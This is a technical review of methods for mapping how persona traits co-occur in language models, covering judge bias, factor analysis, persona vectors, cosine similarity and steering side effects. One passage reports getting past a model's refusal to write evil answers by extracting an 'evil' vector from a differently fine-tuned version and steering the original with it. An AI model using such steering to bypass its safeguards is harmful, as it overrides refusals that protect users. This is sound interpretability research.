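Using a judge model to score traits avoids the problem of personas rating themselves too favorably, but the judge may infer one trait from another, such as by giving a character a lower honesty score for being rude. This is a particular problem here because the judge is also a language model and has probably learned much the same associations as the model under study. The map could then reflect the judge's associations rather than which traits co-occur in the personas.

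Earlier answers can also influence later ones. Moon and colleagues asked their survey questions in sequence, with all previous answers in context, and *Anamnesis* adds an instruction to keep those answers in mind. This makes respondents more consistent, but it is a drawback for a trait map because a persona that happens to give one callous answer may then give others to match.

The best single way to keep a judge's impression of one trait from affecting its score for another is to score the traits on different texts by the same persona. For each trait, the researcher starts a fresh continuation from the persona's life story, such as a code review to measure carelessness and a reply to a confused customer to measure contempt. The judge scores one text for one trait at a time, without seeing the life story. The researcher can estimate the judge's effect by also scoring both traits on the same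 text. If the correlation is 0.40 within texts and 0.25 across them, up to 0.15 may come from the judge, though some of the gap could be real, because an angry persona may be temporarily both ruder and sloppier.

Using separate texts does not help if the judge's scores are affected by something that appears throughout a persona's writing, such as bad spelling. A judge from another model family may not have the same bias, and a test of whether the password ended up in the code does not depend on spelling.

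### Factor analysis

A large trait map has too many correlations to read one by one, and each has its own error. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden dimensions, called factors, that would account for most of the correlations. It treats each trait score as a weighted sum of the factors, with weights called loadings, plus a remainder specific to that trait. With a single factor, the correlation between two traits should equal the product of their loadings. If cruelty loads at 0.8, dishonesty at 0.7 and contempt at 0.6, the expected correlations are 0.56 for cruelty and dishonesty, 0.48 for cruelty and contempt, and 0.42 for dishonesty and contempt. A single-factor model of 50 traits therefore summarizes 1,225 correlations with 50 loadings.

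Using the factor can make a forecast more accurate, because each loading is estimated from a trait's correlations with all the others and is less noisy than any one correlation. But if dishonesty and contempt actually correlate at 0.60, the factor misses part of the specific link between them, which may be what the developer needs to know about.

The researcher chooses how many factors to keep, how to rotate them, and what to name them. Many rotations reproduce the same correlations equally well, so the researcher picks one that is easy to interpret. Factor analysis also cannot distinguish a real disposition from an artefact. If some personas agree with everything, that tendency will appear as a separate factor.

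Baines and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Cartography*, used factor analysis to look for traits that human psychology might not suggest. They generated 2,500 conversations of 15 turns each, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the assistant and a simulated user who played one of 25 character types in one of 100 scenarios. After each conversation, they asked 72 two-choice questions. They found four factors, which they named tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. The items within each factor agreed well, with internal consistencies of 0.72 to 0.87. The factors partly reappeared in other models, and also when a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered the questionnaire.

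These factors came from a post-trained model, so they describe how one Assistant's manner varies between conversations more than they describe human character. A dimension such as cruelty could emerge only if the conversations varied in cruelty, and an assistant trained to be kind would show little of that variation. Two-way choices protect against a bias toward agreeing, but all 72 answers about a conversation are based on the same transcript, so an overall impression of it could affect many of them. Baines and colleagues also trained adapters for individual traits, which makes theirs one of the few projects to study both co-occurrence and training.

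### Comparisons with human trait correlations

One way to test a trait map is to compare it with correlations among people. Feng and colleagues did this for personas with assigned traits, using the six dimensions of the HEXACO personality model: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. Their human data cover 25,914 people in 16 countries and regions, but they compared correlation matrices using only 500 of these people, 100 each from Taiwan, Japan, Germany, Turkey and the Netherlands.

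The human benchmark of 0.56, against which the best model reached 0.43, comes from comparing groups of only 100 people. At that size, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about 0.2. Psychologists designed the six dimensions to overlap as little as possible, so many of the true correlations are small compared with this error. Two groups of people agreed on the sign of only 72% of the correlations, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 69%. Larger human groups would probably agree with each other much better, which would make the models look worse.

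Feng and colleagues checked their one-trait-at-a-time prompts against data from all 25,914 people, a test that is closer to forecasting. For each standard deviation of change in the prompted trait, they compared how far the other traits moved with the slope in the human data. When they asked for less of a trait, the other traits' movement differed from the human slopes by an average of 0.30 standard deviations in DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.34 in GPT-4o-mini and 0.51 in Llama-3.1-8B. When they asked for more, these errors rose to 0.37, 0.69 and 0.87. Each condition had only about 15 completed questionnaires, but the gap between asking for less and asking for more persisted in several checks.

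Amidei and colleagues instead gave their personas two questionnaires, a 24-item test of extraversion, neuroticism and psychoticism (roughly, coldness and aggression) and a 44-item test of the "big five" traits. The tests agreed on the traits they both measure. Extraversion scores correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 across the two tests, and neuroticism scores at 0.70 to 0.93. Some of that agreement may come from the model copying answers from the persona descriptions. For example, one description said that Alex "rarely stays in the background during social occasions", and the 24-item test asks whether the respondent tends to keep in the background on social occasions.

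The correlations between different traits are more revealing, and they varied widely between models:

| Pair of traits (first test, second test) | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, extraversion | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Extraversion, agreeableness | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Extraversion, conscientiousness | −0.44 | 0.06 | −0.68 | 0.12 | −0.62 |
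| Psychoticism, agreeableness | −0.05 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 0.44 | −0.04 |

Amidei and colleagues expected psychoticism, which covers coldness and aggression, to correlate negatively with agreeableness. None of the models showed a clear negative correlation, and in Llama-3.2-3B the correlation was positive. This is partly because the psychoticism items have low internal consistency (0.39 to 0.64). Extraversion scores from two questionnaires can therefore match almost perfectly while the rest of the trait map depends on which model wrote the personas, so a developer shouldn't rely on a map made with a different model.

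### Is human trait structure a fair reference?

Comparing a map of persona traits with human data can cheaply expose faults in the scoring before anyone pays for a fine-tune. Base models learned about people from text that people wrote, so if the map shows lonely characters as satisfied with life and cruel ones as generous, the scoring is probably faulty.

Human trait structure is much harder to defend as a target. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero et al., 2026) criticises using human personality inventories to characterise and compare language models. *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona* (Yuan, 2026) examines the correlations within a model's answers to a 50-item inventory and describes their geometry as dependent on how the questions are framed. If framing can change the correlations, a close match to human data under one framing is weak evidence of a stable structure in the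 model. Human correlations are not a fixed standard either, since they come from particular populations whose answers also contain yes-saying and flattery.

Correcting a map to match human data would also erase false associations that are needed for forecasting. In one disturbing example, Amidei and colleagues set the psychoticism answers to the maximum, and the share of personas described as non-binary rose from 29% to 89% in GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They know of no research that links psychoticism to non-binary identity in people, and warn that the models may be treating non-binary identities as pathological. In Llama-3.1-70B, the share of male personas rose instead, from 78% to 94%.

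Human correlations are therefore most useful for checking the measurement method. A researcher can include a few pairs of traits whose correlation in people is strong and well established, such as loneliness and life satisfaction, and distrust the scoring if the map doesn't show those correlations. If the map differs from human data elsewhere, the researcher should first repeat the measurement with separate texts and a different judge, and accept the difference if it persists.

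### Measurements on base models

Most of these studies used post-trained models, whose personas tend to be less varied. Moon and colleagues had two base models, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x22B, answer surveys, and compared the correlations between their answers with those in people's answers. They combined the differences across each correlation matrix into one distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. With freely written life stories, the distances ranged from 0.69 to 1.29, against 0.33 to 0.42 between random halves of the human sample. Since each survey had six to eight questions, a typical correlation was off by 0.11 to 0.17, compared with about 0.06 between the human halves. *Anamnesis* repeated the surveys using up to 34,907 stories written by base models, with Llama-3.1-8B answering. Its typical errors were between 0.11 and 0.25, so a larger pool of stories did not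 by itself improve the correlations.

Errors of this size would leave a correlation of 0.5 recognisable and make one of 0.1 useless. But the surveys measured opinions rather than dispositions, asking about matters such as genetically modified food.

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, studied personality and related traits in seven base models and their post-trained versions. They used the answers of 272 Taiwanese students to seven questionnaires covering 16 traits, including empathy, mood, extraversion and loneliness. They gave a model one student's answers to one questionnaire and had it predict the student's answers to the other six, each in a separate run so that predictions could not influence one another. They then compared the resulting correlations with those among the students. A slope of 1 between the two sets means the model's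 correlations are as strong as the students' overall, and a higher slope means they are stronger.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion weights | 1.28 | 1.53 |

Across all seven pairs, the post-trained version's slope was higher by 0.22 on average. This is good evidence that post-training strengthens the links between traits, at least in these two model families. It is also a reason to draw the map from the base model and then check it against the post-trained one. The pattern of correlations in the two larger base models resembled the human pattern, though less closely than two halves of the student sample resembled each other. In all 14 models, traits that were unrelated among the students tended to correlate positively. A tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content could cause this, since three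 of the seven questionnaires had no reverse-worded items, but Hsu and colleagues' design does not isolate that effect.

Whether the models exaggerate human correlations depends on the correction for unreliability. Hsu and colleagues estimated the reliability of the students' scores with Cronbach's alpha, which rises when a respondent's answers to related items agree. It was 0.92 for a seven-item scale and 0.30 for a two-item one. Low reliabilities inflate the corrected human correlations, so with all 16 traits included, the larger models' slopes fell to between 0.62 and 0.92, which would mean the models understate the human correlations. When only traits with a reliability of at least 0.80 were included, the slopes were 1.22 to 1.36. Hsu and colleagues trust the second result because alpha is unstable for two-item scales. In the worked example, if the reliability of contempt were 0.3 instead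 of 0.6, the corrected correlation would rise from 0.62 to 0.87.

Hsu and colleagues took the model's most probable answer to each item, which leaves out the variation that real respondents would show and can distort the measured correlations. Suppose a model has correctly learned that an answer correlates with a known trait at 0.3, but it always gives its best guess. Its guesses will correlate almost perfectly with the trait if they move smoothly with it, and not at all if they all round to the same answer on a five-point scale. Sampling answers at a temperature of 1 avoids both problems, so it is the better choice for building a trait map.

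The students' answers also fixed the personas, so the study measures what a base model infers about one trait from another, not which characters it would write unprompted. Nobody appears to have published the full measurement, which would use life stories that a base model wrote freely, separate texts for each trait, and scores for dispositions such as honesty, cruelty and carelessness. Public collections of these life stories already exist. With 1,000 stories, 20 traits and five texts per trait, a researcher would need to generate and judge 100,000 short texts.

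## Persona vectors and the similarity of trait directions

A researcher with access to a model's activations can map traits without sampling personas, by finding one direction per trait and measuring how close the directions are. The usual method needs only about 200 answers per trait. The map shows how similar the directions are, which can differ a great deal from how often the traits occur together.

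### Extracting a persona vector

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Developers use them to steer models, to monitor fine-tuning and to flag training data that might shift a trait. The method, which *Steering at the Source* (2026) summarises, relies on contrastive prompting: a model answers the same questions under instructions to show a trait and under instructions that suppress it. To extract a vector for hostility, a researcher would take these steps:

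1. Write five pairs of system prompts, which are instructions placed before the user's message. One prompt in each pair calls for hostile answers and the other for friendly ones.
2. Write 20 questions that hostile and friendly speakers would answer differently, such as what to say to a roommate who keeps eating your food.
3. Have the model answer every question under every prompt, which gives 100 answers of each kind.
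4. Have a judge model score the answers for hostility and coherence, and discard any that are garbled or do not fit their prompt.
5. Record the model's activations at one layer, average them over the tokens of each answer, and then average over all the answers of each kind.
6. Subtract the friendly average from the hostile one.

If h is the average activation over one answer's tokens, the persona vector is

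v = mean of h over hostile answers − mean of h over friendly answers

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of answers have in common, such as the topics of the questions. Any systematic difference between them remains, even if it is unrelated to the trait. For example, if the hostile answers are also shorter, the vector will partly represent short answers.

The method fails when a model refuses to show the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to extract an "evil" vector from OpenAI's post-trained model gpt-oss-20b, but the model wouldn't write any evil answers. They instead took a vector from a version that another developer had fine-tuned to put completing the task ahead of honesty and consent. When they added this vector to the original model's activations, its answers scored as high as 62 out of 100 for evil. The original model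 evidently had a usable direction for the trait, even though the prompts could not elicit evil answers.

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) reports similar trouble with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the prompts named only the trait, the model gave too few usable answers for the harmful end of 18 of 54 morally loaded scales. Adding a fictional character known for the trait, such as the cunning Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, produced enough usable answers for all 54. Base models haven't been trained to refuse, which is one reason to extract vectors from them.

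### Cosine similarity

For two trait vectors u and v, the cosine of the angle between them is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The dot product u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose a model's activations had only two entries. If they average (5, 6) over hostile answers and (2, 2) over friendly ones, the hostility vector is the difference, (3, 4). If they average (6, 4) over dishonest answers and (2, 1) over honest ones, the dishonesty vector is (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, so their cosine is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.96. If the vector for humour is (4, −3), its cosine with hostility is (12 − 12) / 25 = 0.

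A cosine of 0.4 between two trait vectors may be ordinary, even though two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional activation space of Qwen2.5-7B would almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. This is because trait vectors are concentrated in a small part of the space. The 385 that Geng and colleagues extracted occupy only about five dimensions, as measured by the participation ratio. If the vectors are about equally long, this implies a typical cosine of about 0.44, positive or negative. The cosine of a trait pair should therefore be compared with those of other trait pairs in the same model.

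The cosine also leaves out which characters the model writes. Suppose a researcher measures each persona's traits by multiplying its average activation by the trait vectors. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, a table of how much each entry varies across personas and which entries vary together. The correlation between the two traits is then

r = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

This equals the cosine if the personas vary equally and independently in every direction, which is unlikely. In the two-entry example, hostility and humour have a cosine of 0. If the first entry has a variance of 4 across personas, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are independent, then

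r = 36 / √(52 × 73) ≈ 0.58

The hostile personas would be much funnier than average, even though the hostility and humor directions are at right angles. A researcher who has already sampled personas can do this calculation with little extra work to find how much of the difference between the two maps comes from the population.

### Persona vectors in base models

Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with third-person descriptions of a character called Alex. In one description Alex sets out to make others suffer, and in its counterpart he is devoted to human wellbeing. The paper also turned the questions into the openings of hypothetical situations, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". The base model continued the text, and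 a judge model removed continuations that were incoherent or out of character.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied this method to 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B saved during pretraining, using the traits evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. To test each vector, they added it to the activations and measured whether the model's text showed more of the trait. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The directions may form even earlier, since the method works only once a model can write coherent text. The evil vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector had little effect even at the end.

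Vectors from the base model also steered the post-trained versions of OLMo-3, though post-training changed how strongly some of them worked. The effect of the evil and sycophancy vectors fell mainly when the developers trained the model on preferred and rejected answers. The effect of the impoliteness vector had already fallen during supervised fine-tuning. Results were broadly similar in a second model, Apertus-8B, but evil vectors taken before it had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the post-trained version.

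A vector can steer a model without being close to the final direction. The earliest OLMo-3 vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, an angle of more than 70 degrees. Successful steering therefore shows that an old vector still contains something relevant to the trait, but not that the direction has stayed the same. Zeng and colleagues also note, citing a proof in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), that a vector can change behaviour as intended without being the only or complete representation of the trait.

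These findings support part of the fourth premise, that the structure of a base model's personas survives post-training. They show that directions for individual traits persist, but a trait map describes how pairs of traits are related. For example, a base model's hostile characters might often be liars, and post-training might make liars rare but leave blunt, honest characters unchanged. The directions for hostility and dishonesty could both survive while the correlation between the two traits disappeared. To test the premise fully, researchers would have to extract many trait vectors from both the base model and the post-trained model, compare the two sets of cosines, and compare personas sampled from each model.

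The evil and impoliteness vectors changed in parallel during pretraining, which hints that some relations between traits are stable. But the prompts for the two traits overlap, which could explain this. The evil Alex chooses words that wound, which is also impolite, and the opposites of both the evil and the impolite Alex are considerate people who take care of others. Also, four traits give only six pairs to compare.

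*The Assistant Axis* compares the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B more directly, using vectors for roles such as "analyst" and "bard". The two versions' vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99 for every role. Both sets of vectors were computed from answers that the post-trained model wrote, so the result is good evidence that the two versions represent the same text in nearly the same way, but it does not show that they would portray the same characters when generating their own text.

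### Maps of trait space

*The Assistant Axis* also maps 240 traits in three post-trained models. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular dimensions along which a set of vectors varies most. Four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variance in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, and seven did in Llama 3.3 70B. The largest dimension in each model ran roughly from conscientious to impulsive, with traits such as "calm" and "methodical" at one end and "flippant" and "mercurial" at the other.

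This suggests that a handful of dimensions can summarise most of the differences between trait directions, partly because the list of traits includes near-synonyms, which add vectors without adding dimensions. The remaining 30% of the variance could also include a link that a developer needs to know about, such as one between carelessness about security and contempt for users.

Another difficulty is that developers train the Assistant to be calm and methodical rather than flippant or bitter, so the largest dimension might reflect that training instead of which traits go together in characters. When the researchers analysed 275 roles in the same way, the largest dimension separated assistant-like roles, such as reviewers and consultants, from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards. They defined the Assistant axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average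 of the role vectors.

To find out what this axis represents before post-training, they extracted it from post-trained models and added it to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. The base models then completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". Pushing towards the Assistant end produced more therapists and consultants and fewer speakers with a religious purpose. Speakers also more often called themselves friendly, kind or helpful. The axis therefore seems to build on a distinction that base models already make between helpful professionals and other characters. But characters sampled freely from a base model might differ most in some other way, such as how educated they sound.

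Zeng and colleagues tested whether persona vectors work for a wider range of behaviour, using 53 traits that cover therapy, teaching, general personality and the work of AI agents. They called a trait "natural" if the model already showed it strongly and steering added little, "steerable" if steering raised it from a lower level, and "intractable" if neither was true or the extraction failed.

| Model | Steerable | Natural | Intractable |
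|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28 | 24 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 29 | 6, including evil |

About half of the results were natural, including those for all nine agent traits, such as "resourceful" and "goal-oriented", in both models. For these traits, the usual check of adding the vector and seeing whether the score rises is not very informative, because the scores have almost no room to rise. The evidence for cosines involving these traits is therefore weaker. Subtracting the vector and seeing whether the trait declines would be a better check, but Zeng and colleagues did not do this systematically. They also did not compare their vectors with random ones of the same length, a check that Moskvoretskii and colleagues did run.

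### Comparing 385 traits with human ratings

Geng and colleagues tested whether a model's trait directions are related in the same way as people's impressions of characters. Their human data came from an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers rated fictional characters on scales such as cowardly–brave. For each pair of scales, they correlated the average ratings across 2,000 characters to measure which traits go together in characters as audiences see them. They also extracted vectors for 385 scales from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and computed the similarity of all 73,920 pairs.

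The two maps correlated at 0.765. After Geng and colleagues excluded pairs within groups of near-synonyms, the correlation was still 0.708. Subtracting the average of all the vectors, which would remove any style common to every prompt, made almost no difference. Removing the largest dimension lowered the correlation to 0.61, so the agreement doesn't depend only on a single contrast such as good versus bad.

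The correlation of 0.765 is strong evidence that direction similarity and perceived co-occurrence are related overall, at least in this model. It is weaker evidence about any particular pair, since it leaves about 41% of the variance unexplained. Agreement also varied by scale. For empath–psychopath, the similarities with the other scales had a correlation of 0.92 with the human correlations, while for aloof–obsessed the figure was about zero.

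The fictional characters in the prompts may have inflated the result. For each scale, Geng and colleagues used the five highest-rated characters and the five lowest-rated. There were 385 scales and 877 different characters, so the average character appeared in the prompts for about four scales. Two scales that correlate strongly in the human ratings will tend to share some characters at their extremes, which could make their vectors more similar. On the 220 scales where every type of prompt worked, the correlation with the human map was 0.775 with characters and trait words, and 0.635 with trait words alone. Some of that difference may be because the characters produced clearer examples of the traits, but 0.635 is the safer estimate.

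The human ratings have their own bias. *Inferential Costs of Trait Centrality in Impression Formation* describes how people use beliefs about which traits go together to fill in what they don't know about someone. A viewer who has seen a character be kind may assume that the character is also honest. This bias matters little for predicting a language model's behavior, because the model has learned from text by people who hold the same beliefs.

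Geng and colleagues also used the vectors to infer personality from the quoted dialogue of 256 characters not used in the prompts. The median correlation between the inferred profiles and the human ratings was 0.33. Some of the clearest failures were characters who speak differently from how they act. Little John's blunt lines made him appear cold and self-interested, but audiences see him as a warm companion. This is worrying for traits such as dishonesty, which good liars hide when they speak.

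### Style, meaning or co-occurrence?

*PERSONA* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.75 between the directions for "calm" and "dependable", and 0.64 between "outgoing" and "careless". It attributes these similarities to stereotypes in the training text. Results from Amidei and colleagues offer some support for the link between "outgoing" and "careless", since the more extraverted personas were less conscientious in three of the five models. But two directions can also be close because the prompts for both traits share a style, or because the model treats the traits as related in meaning.

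The reason two trait directions are similar affects what a developer should expect from a fine-tune. If the similarity comes from a shared style, it may predict side effects only when the training data also have that style. If the traits overlap in meaning, a rise in both may be the same change measured twice. If the traits are distinct and the model learned to associate them from the people in its training text, the similarity could warn of a real side effect.

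Shared style can make two trait vectors similar, because contrasting prompts often differ in more than the trait. For formality, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* contrasts a professional email about the quarter's results with a text to a friend about the same results. The resulting vector could represent a work setting as well as formality. If the prompts for "diligent" also contrasted work with leisure, the vectors for "formal" and "diligent" would be similar even if the traits were unrelated.

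Psychologists have a standard design for checking whether a relation between traits comes from the way the traits were measured. They measure several traits by several methods and see whether the relation holds across methods. *Measuring the menu, not the food* traces this design to Campbell and Fiske in 1959. For persona vectors, a researcher could extract a hostility vector from dialogues and a dishonesty vector from stories, then swap the formats and average the cosine similarities of the two pairs. A similarity that appears only when both vectors come from the same format is probably due to style.

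The format of the text used to extract a trait vector can greatly affect its direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted evil vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and stories, and every pair had a cosine below 0.5. These vectors for a single trait were less similar than the ones *PERSONA* found for "outgoing" and "careless", although the two papers used different models. Changing the judge model had much less effect, and vectors for the same trait still had cosines of at least 0.93. Some of the effect of format probably came from real differences in content. For instance, the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of ideals and very little sadism.

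Comparing vectors across formats also makes true relations look weaker. If two extractions of the same trait have a cosine of only 0.45, a true cosine of 0.6 between two traits will appear as about 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27. The researcher can correct for this by dividing the observed cosine by 0.45, as with unreliable trait scores.

Similarity of meaning is harder to separate from co-occurrence because traits with similar meanings usually occur together in people as well. *Rethinking psychometrics through LLMs* compared the wording of questionnaire items with the correlations between people's answers. For 30 of 42 items on a test of depression, anxiety and stress, the item closest in meaning also had the most strongly correlated answers. The same was true of 30 of 50 items on a "big five" personality test.

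The prompts can also make two traits overlap in meaning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe evil as using deception and cruelty, and that definition alone is likely to make an evil vector similar to a dishonesty vector. Researchers can reduce this problem by writing narrow prompts and checking that the prompts for one trait don't mention the other.

To separate the two explanations statistically, the researcher can score how similar the trait descriptions are in meaning and then test whether co-occurrence still predicts the cosines. Suppose that, over all pairs of traits, cosine correlates with co-occurrence at 0.6, and that similarity of meaning correlates with each of them at 0.7. The correlation that remains after accounting for meaning is

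(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.11 / 0.51 ≈ 0.22

The relation between the two maps would then look strong mostly because of what the trait words mean. Pairs such as "outgoing" and "careless" are the most informative, since neither word implies the other.

A researcher could test for learned associations more directly by training two copies of a small base model further, each on a different set of invented stories. Outgoing characters would be careless in one set and careful in the other, but both sets would use the same vocabulary and have the same number of characters of each kind. If the cosine between the "outgoing" and "careless" directions then differed between the two copies, the cause would be the characters in the stories, since the words would mean the same thing in both.

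Removing the overlap between trait directions is a poor way to clean up a map, because the overlap seems to contain part of what makes each vector work. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that making all the "big five" directions perpendicular substantially weakened steering, so it separated only the pairs with cosines above 0.5. Even so, steering experiments have found that a high cosine between two directions is a poor predictor of whether steering one trait will change the other.

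## Steering one trait and measuring the rest

Steering means adding a trait's direction to a model's activations while the model writes. Let h be an activation at one layer and v the trait's direction, scaled to length 1. The steered activation is

h′ = h + α × n × v

Here n is the average length of the activations at that layer, and α is the strength the researcher chooses. At α = 0.05, the push is 5% as long as a typical activation. A negative α pushes away from the trait. The researcher applies the push at every token, and the later layers compute from the altered activations. The weights don't change, so the model returns to normal as soon as the steering stops.

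Steering coupling, the change in one trait when a researcher steers another, is a causal measure. Suppose a model's hostile characters lie mainly because many of them are criminals. Hostility and dishonesty would then correlate across personas, but steering a librarian towards hostility might produce a rude librarian who still tells the truth. Feng and colleagues warn of this difference when they compare people with prompted models, because their human figures are associations while their model figures are changes caused by the prompts. A weakness of steering is that a vector may contain a writing style or a second trait along with the intended one.

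### Five perpendicular directions

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, steered two post-trained models along directions for the "big five" traits. In one condition, they first made the five directions perpendicular to one another. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. Each number is a judge model's score, from 1 to 5, after steering towards the trait, minus its score after steering away.

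| Steered trait | Agreeableness | Extraversion | Openness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.8 | −3.1 |
| Extraversion | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.9 | −0.4 | −2.5 |
| Openness | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 | −3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.6 | −1.1 | 1.4 | 2.9 | −2.0 |
| Neuroticism | −3.1 | −1.6 | −1.4 | −2.5 | 3.3 |

Steering openness raised extraversion slightly more than it raised openness, even though the cosine between the two directions was zero. A cosine of zero therefore doesn't guarantee that steering one trait will leave the other unchanged. The pleasant traits mostly rose together while neuroticism fell. The same judge model scored all five traits, so some of that pattern could reflect its overall assessment of the text rather than the individual traits.

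In the table, steering agreeableness raised extraversion by 2.4, while steering extraversion raised agreeableness by only 1.3. This difference is weak evidence of a real asymmetry, because the steering may have been stronger for agreeableness than for extraversion. Effects with opposite signs would be better evidence, but finding them takes a larger table.

### A cross-effect matrix for 67 behaviours

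In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built such a table, which they call a cross-effect matrix, for three post-trained models: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their 67 behaviours include empathy, humour, thoroughness, strictness in refusing requests and the habit of writing tests for code. They extracted a direction for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, and kept it only if steering along it changed the behaviour's judged score. This left 52 directions in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. The behaviours that failed this test still have columns in the matrix, because researchers can measure effects on a behaviour they can't steer.

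A behaviour can change only where it has an occasion to appear, so Ong and colleagues used 96 prompts from six kinds of situation. "Book me a flight", for example, gives the model a chance to ask for the missing details. They steered every direction at five strengths, within a range where the text stayed coherent, and drew four answers per prompt at each strength. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours, using a separate pass for each. For every prompt they fitted a straight line to the scores, and then they averaged the slopes:

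M(A → B) = average over prompts of the slope of B's score against α, when steering A

The effect is the total change in a trait's score over the range of steering strengths, which is the change per unit of strength multiplied by the width of the range. If the score for admitting uncertainty rises steadily from 2.0 at the lowest strength to 2.3 at the highest, the effect is +0.3.

Each Gemma matrix has 3,432 pairs to test, so the usual 5% threshold could produce about 172 false alarms. Ong and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold so that false alarms should make up at most about 5% of the pairs that pass. Even so, 33% of pairs passed in Gemma-3-4B, 49% in Gemma-3-12B and 50% in Qwen2.5-7B. The median effect among the pairs that passed was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions moved scores by about 0.007 points in a small check.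 Steering some behaviours caused far more side effects than steering others. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed nine.

These results are strong evidence that side effects are common, but any single entry in the matrix is less certain. A second judge model from another family ranked answers much as the first one did (a correlation of 0.93). However, when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the researcher and the judge agreed well on only four.

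In other experiments, side effects differed between models or exceeded the intended change. In *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), steering against hallucination, the tendency to make things up, shifted political answers by up to 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another. A coupling measured in one model may therefore have the opposite sign in another.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, added a hallucination vector while fine-tuning models on data that taught hallucination. This technique is meant to keep the training from building the trait into the weights. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest setting lowered hallucination only to 77%, but it cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72% to 4%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely moved, so a developer who checked only those would have missed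 the safety change. Much of that change may have been repair, since the fine-tuning data had probably weakened the model's refusals. Each result comes from a single run.

### How steered text differs from ordinary text

A single pattern, running from elaboration to terseness, accounts for about 64% of the variance in each of the three cross-effect matrices. Directions that raise initiative also tend to increase examples and step-by-step teaching, and to reduce punchy or minimal answers. After putting all behaviours on the same scale, Ong and colleagues estimated that each matrix has about five effective dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 after random shuffling. Differences in answer length explain at most 19% of the couplings. Removing the elaboration-to-terseness pattern leaves about half of the significant couplings mostly intact.

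In unsteered answers, the dominant pattern explains only 8.6% to 10% of the variance. It also differs from the steering pattern, and the two patterns' rankings of the behaviours correlate at only 0.05 to 0.27. This is the most important result for anyone hoping to predict interventions from a trait map, because co-occurrence is measured in unsteered text. A researcher who had studied only unsteered answers would have had little reason to expect steering to mostly make the model more or less elaborate.

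The percentages probably exaggerate the gap. The unsteered figure comes from single answers, whose random variation dilutes any shared pattern, while the cross-effect matrix contains averages over many answers. But random variation is a poor explanation for the low correlation between the two patterns.

The unsteered answers also all came from the Assistant responding to different prompts. Characters sampled from a base model vary far more than the Assistant does across prompts, and some are much more talkative than others. Correlations among such characters might resemble the steering results better, but Ong and colleagues did not sample any characters from a base model.

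Steering may also push a model into states that ordinary text never produces. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared steering in a straight line with steering along the curved surface on which the model's natural activations lie. Straight-line steering led to outputs far from the model's natural ones, while steering along the surface kept outputs close to them. To check for this, a researcher can produce the trait with a prompt instead and measure the other traits again. Prompting is a reasonable comparison because *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which measured eleven side effects in two models, found no steering method with a clearly better trade-off between intended and unintended changes.

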